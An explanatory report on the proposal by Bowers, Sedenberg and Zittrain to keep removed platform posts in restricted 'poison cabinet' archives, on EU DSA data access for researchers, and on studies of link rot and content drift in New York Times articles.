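Bowers and his co-authors wanted removed posts to be preserved so that outsiders could check what platforms had taken down. If a platform deletes a post and keeps no record, nobody can later tell whether it followed its own rules. They wanted linked pages to be preserved so that later readers could still see the sources people had relied on as evidence at the time.

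Bowers and Zittrain set out the first version of their proposal, an archive of disinformation and platforms' responses to it, near the end of their January 2020 article. Platforms might withhold the records for some months and then show them only to accredited academic researchers fully independent of the company. Bowers and Zittrain proposed the delay because publishing such data immediately can revive a suppressed campaign or show propagandists how platforms catch them.

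In April 2021 the Knight First Amendment Institute published a long essay by Bowers, Elaine Sedenberg and Zittrain that developed the idea. They extended it from disinformation to anything a platform moderates, and from a delay of months to one that might last decades. Sedenberg was then leading global research and academic engagement for Facebook's privacy and data policy team, and was also an affiliate of the Berkman Klein Center. Her job at Facebook, which the essay discloses in its author notes, is relevant to its sympathetic account of why companies hesitate to share data.

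Facebook reported acting against 1.6 million pieces of content for hate speech in the last quarter of 2017 and 22.5 million in the second quarter of 2020. Platforms mostly did not disclose the individual decisions behind such totals. Some kept removed posts for a while to handle appeals or comply with the law, and others deleted them entirely.

### The German poison cabinet

The essay's model was the *Giftschrank*, or poison cabinet, a restricted part of a library for material that the authorities consider unfit for general readers. Daphne Keller, the Stanford legal scholar, had suggested the name in a 2016 conversation. In the 16th century the Duke of Bavaria locked away hundreds of heretical books instead of destroying them, so that members of his court and his allies in the church could study their opponents' arguments.

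Libraries sometimes bought books specifically for these cabinets. In 1819 Bavaria's State Library acquired more than 2,900 works of erotic literature, which it kept in a cabinet that needed two keys. It did not fully add them to its public catalogue until 1967.

After the Second World War, Germans and the occupying Allies had to decide what to do with Nazi writings. Destroying every copy would have resembled the Nazis' book burnings. The Bavarian government received the copyright to Hitler's works and banned reprints until it expired at the end of 2015. Because millions of copies of *Mein Kampf* already existed, libraries added checks to the lending process rather than simply locking the book away.

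### How a platform's cabinet would work

A platform would begin by choosing what to record. Saving everything might be too ambitious at first, so Bowers, Sedenberg and Zittrain suggested starting with a single election, crisis or new rule. A platform could also keep a brief entry for every moderation decision and a much more detailed one, perhaps including the post itself, for decisions on a few important subjects. Company staff and outside researchers would make these choices together and invite public comment.

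The platform's software would then save each record at the moment of moderation, noting the action and the reason for it. The records would go into a dark archive, which only its keeper can open until some later date. Before then, archivists would remove personal details and organise the material.

Researchers could apply for access once the archive opened. Those who passed vetting would agree to rules on handling the data, and might have to work on site. Alternatively, they could query a statistical system that returned results without releasing the underlying records. They would be free to publish whatever they found. When the research period ended, the keeper could close the archive again and preserve it, or a sample of it, for future historians.

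A platform could run the archive itself, but Bowers and his co-authors thought accountability would be greatest if a library or group of libraries held it. The platform would then have less control over who could use the archive, although it could still make its continued involvement a condition of handing over the data.

### Misinformation about Covid-19

The essay's main example was the wave of false claims about Covid-19. Releasing platforms' records during the pandemic might have exposed the people who posted the claims, helped the claims spread again and shown adversaries how moderation worked. Bowers and his co-authors expected these risks to fall once enough people had been vaccinated, but the records would stay useful for much longer because researchers would return to them in any later health crisis.

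Platforms could start saving records immediately and leave the harder decisions until the emergency was over. They had relied more on automated moderation after the pandemic disrupted the work of human reviewers, and the saved records would let researchers study how well it had worked. If several platforms contributed to one archive, researchers could also compare how they had handled the same false story.

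The essay's list of conspiracy narratives includes the claim that the virus originated in a laboratory, which governments and scientists later treated as an open question. That strengthens the case for keeping records, because people may come to disagree with a platform's judgement of what was false. However, Bowers and his co-authors also let platforms postpone deciding whether to open an archive, so a company could have accepted the plan while promising very little.

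They also proposed two archives for Facebook's Oversight Board. One would preserve the material the Board considered in each case, and the other would record how Facebook enforced its rules after a ruling. If the Board decided that groups organising protests against quarantine could stay up, for example, it might ask for a record of all later actions against their pages.

### Risks and replies

Privacy is a harder problem for removed posts than for banned books, because many people wrote their posts only for family and friends. Bowers and his co-authors wanted archivists to remove identifying details, but conceded that this could also remove context researchers need. Methods that hide someone's identity today may no longer work when the archive opens. They gave the example of an 18-year-old who posts hate speech, then regrets and deletes it, while the archive keeps it permanently. European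 law gives people a right to have some personal data erased, and archivists might have to alter the archive repeatedly to honour such requests.

Their answer was to restrict access and hold researchers to a code of conduct. Delay might help a little, since an author is harder to identify through a search engine once the original post is gone. But much would still depend on whether the people given access could be trusted.

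A large store of harmful material would also attract hackers, and some propagandists might be proud to be included. Bowers and his co-authors suggested secure rooms and audits of researchers' queries. They also proposed laws to protect an archive, or custody by a third party, because governments or litigants might sue to open it early. In a footnote, they mentioned encryption that would keep an archive locked until a chosen condition was met. Bowers was working on a separate paper about this with Jayshree Sarathy and Zittrain.

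Some of the essay's incentives for companies could weaken accountability. Bowers and his co-authors noted that time limits for lawsuits might expire before an archive opened, and that after several decades most current employees would have retired with their company shares. Both make it easier for a company to agree, but the people responsible might never face consequences.

The first company to reveal how much hate speech it hosts also takes a commercial risk, because it may look worse than competitors that reveal nothing. Bowers and his co-authors thought that companies could reduce this risk by acting together, and that a shared system would be cheaper. Only a few platforms could afford to build their own. If libraries took over the work, they would face high costs and need long-term funding from platforms, foundations or someone else.

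Bowers and his co-authors warned that the choice of researchers could involve favouritism. A small group would be easier to supervise but might consist mostly of people from elite universities, and requiring a university post would favour American and European ideas of who counts as a researcher. They suggested that independent research organisations choose the participants, or that universities manage access for their own staff, but they left the question open.

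Poison cabinets have also been tools of repression. East Germany used them for material reflecting Western culture and ideas, and many East German researchers could rarely see it. Bowers and his co-authors argued that a platform should use a cabinet only for material it would otherwise have to delete, and only if a less restrictive option would not work as well. Under those conditions, the archive would give researchers more access than they had before.

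This is a good answer to the charge of censorship, but it does not deal with surveillance. Bowers and his co-authors recognised that an authoritarian government could use an archive to find people whose opinions it disliked. They proposed keeping archives regional and limiting access by police and intelligence agencies. Those limits would be least reliable where people most needed them, because the government would have to respect them.

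### Smaller first steps

A complete system was unrealistic at first, so Bowers and his co-authors suggested ways to begin without one. Users could donate examples of harmful posts they had seen, and researchers could deposit collections they had already made. These approaches would require less from the companies, but the data might be less reliable and access to it harder to control.

Companies could also contribute to a shared archive. Bowers and his co-authors cited Lumen as an example. It is the Berkman Klein Center's database of removal requests, and it already held more than 10 million notices. *The Wall Street Journal* had used it to investigate improper copyright requests to Google, and Google then reportedly restored more than 52,000 links. Lumen shows that many companies can use one system, although it lacks the access controls that a poison cabinet would need.

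The essay's most demanding option was legislation. Governments could protect archives from some kinds of liability, or go further and also require large platforms to keep certain data about removed content for a fixed period.

### What European law provides

After the essay appeared, researchers lost some important sources of data that platforms had provided voluntarily. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, noted that Twitter, now X, withdrew its free data service for academics in 2023 and that Meta closed its transparency tool CrowdTangle in 2024.

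The European Union's Digital Services Act has created legal ways to get some of what Bowers and his co-authors wanted. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) describe a database of moderation decisions and two kinds of research access under Article 40 of the law. The access rules apply to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU.

| System | What it covers | Who can use it |
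|---|---|---|
| DSA Transparency Database | Moderation actions in the EU, in almost real time | The public |
| Article 40(12) | Data already public on the largest services | Independent researchers, including those at non-profit organisations |
| Article 40(4) | Data that is not public | Vetted researchers at research institutions |
| Proposed poison cabinet | Moderation records and some of the removed posts | Accredited researchers, usually after a delay |

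Access under Article 40(4) resembles the poison cabinet in several ways. National regulators vet the researchers, so platforms do not choose them. Researchers may have to work in a secure system, which a third party can run. They must also promise to publish their results for free.

However, the centre's account of these rules mentions no duty to preserve removed posts for future research. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request for data that does not exist, which could include posts the platform has already deleted. The database tracks moderation actions, and the centre does not describe it as an archive of the posts themselves. Research under Article 40 must also concern systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections, public health or fundamental rights. A historian with a different question would have no clear way to get access, and no library is responsible for keeping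 the material for later generations.

Getting access has also been difficult. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) described how their team applied for TikTok data on the day the application portal opened in October 2025. They were studying paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election, and asked for TikTok's internal enforcement guidelines and posts that users had reported, among other things. In February 2026 the Irish regulator, which handles TikTok, rejected the request on five of seven grounds. The team had not proved that its members qualified as researchers, because it sent documents in the wrong language.

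Goanta and Iamnitchi accepted that such sensitive data needs strict safeguards. They advised future applicants to involve their university's lawyers, data protection staff and security staff from the start. Universities with many such staff will find this easier, so the rules may favour the same elite institutions that worried Bowers and his co-authors.

Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). They had still approved none by mid-September, according to a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, which Bruns (2026) reported in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*. Weller also found the platforms' catalogues of available data superficial.

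The EU has done more to enforce access to public data. It fined X €120 million for several breaches, including failing to give researchers such access, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA Two Years On*.

### Broken links in *The New York Times*

Most of the web changes or disappears without any content moderator's involvement. Less than two weeks after the poison cabinet essay, Zittrain, Bowers and Stanton (2021) published *The Paper of Record Meets an Ephemeral Web*, which measured how this had affected links in *The New York Times*. They looked for link rot, where a link no longer leads to any page, and content drift, where it still works but the page has changed.

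Zittrain and two colleagues had already found in 2014 that nearly half the links in US Supreme Court opinions led to material that had vanished or changed significantly. After Justice Samuel Alito cited a web page in one opinion, someone bought the address and replaced the page with a joke about how briefly online information lasts.

The newspaper's digital team supplied the new data, which covered articles from the launch of its website in 1996 to mid-2019. The data included 553,693 articles with 2,283,445 links to outside websites. The researchers tested only the 72% of links that were *deep links*, which lead to a particular page rather than a site's homepage.

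A program visited each address. It counted a link as dead if the site returned an error or did not respond, or if a deep link redirected to the site's homepage. It treated other redirects as working.

A quarter of the deep links were dead, and 53% of the articles with deep links had at least one dead one. Older links had fared much worse:

| Year of article | Dead links |
|---|---|
| 1998 | 72% |
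| 2008 | 43% |
| 2018 | 6% |

The authors and law library staff then opened a random sample of 4,500 links that the program had marked as working. They compared each page with the article to judge whether the relevant information was still there, and found it missing in 13% of cases. The share was 4% for links from 2019 and about 25% for those from ten years earlier.

Nearly all the drift came from ordinary updates. For instance, a 2008 article about a congressional race linked to a New York City councilman's page, but the link now led to the page of the district's current council member. Only about 1% of the drifted links led to sites that had changed hands and been put to another use.

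If the sample is representative, about 10% of all deep links still worked but had drifted. Together with the dead links, that means roughly 35% no longer led readers to what the journalist intended.

Age explained much of the difference between sections of the paper. About 36% of links in Sports were dead, compared with 13% in The Upshot, but the Sports links were more than twice as old on average. To adjust for this, Zittrain and colleagues worked out how many dead links each section would have if its links had died at the site-wide rate for each year. They then calculated:

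relative rot rate = (actual dead links − expected dead links) ÷ expected dead links

Health did best among the 15 largest sections, with about 17% fewer dead links than expected. The report names Travel as the worst, but says that just over 17% of its links had rotted. That would be better than the overall average, so the report probably means that Travel had 17% more dead links than expected.

Links to government and university pages were also more likely to break. The White House keeps the same web address, for example, but each new administration changes the site behind it.

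### How reliable are the figures?

Zittrain and colleagues called their estimate of link rot a lower bound because their program could not detect "soft 404s", error pages that a website wrongly reports as working. The program may also have overcounted dead links, because it counted a "forbidden" response as one, and some websites send that response to automated visitors while letting ordinary readers in.

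The check for content drift covered only links from the last 11 years of the data, so it probably missed some of the worst cases. The report's dates are also inconsistent, since the links came from articles published between 2006 and April 2019 according to its methodology, but the results include figures for 1998.

The researchers excluded links to social media accounts from the analysis, so their results provide little evidence about the loss of posts on platforms, which was the subject of the poison cabinet essay.

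### Preserving what journalists link to

*What the ephemerality of the Web means for your hyperlinks* (2021), which the same authors wrote for the *Columbia Journalism Review*, proposes that journalists decide what each link is for. An ordinary link is suitable if readers need the latest information. If the link is evidence for a claim, the journalist should link to a permanent copy of the page as it looked at the time.

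They wanted newsrooms to work with librarians on tools that would make this quick, and to develop better ways of detecting broken and altered links automatically. For older articles, publishers could replace dead links with copies from the Internet Archive, as Wikipedia's volunteers already did. Bowers and his co-authors had all worked on one of the solutions they mentioned, Harvard's web page saving service Perma.cc, and they disclosed this interest in the article.

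Later research suggests the problem extends well beyond one newspaper. The Pew Research Center tested nearly a million pages that had existed at some point between 2013 and 2023 and found that about a quarter no longer opened, according to Archivarix's *How long does a web page live*. Even among pages only a year old, about 8% no longer opened. Pew also found at least one broken reference link in 54% of Wikipedia articles.

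The Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) measured how much its Wayback Machine, a public collection of saved web pages, could recover. In its sample, 26% of addresses no longer worked, made up of 16% with a copy in the Wayback Machine and 10% without one. Another 18% still worked but had no copy, so those pages could be lost if their owners took them down. Like the Harvard researchers, the Internet Archive did not check for soft 404s. Other web archives may hold some of the missing pages.
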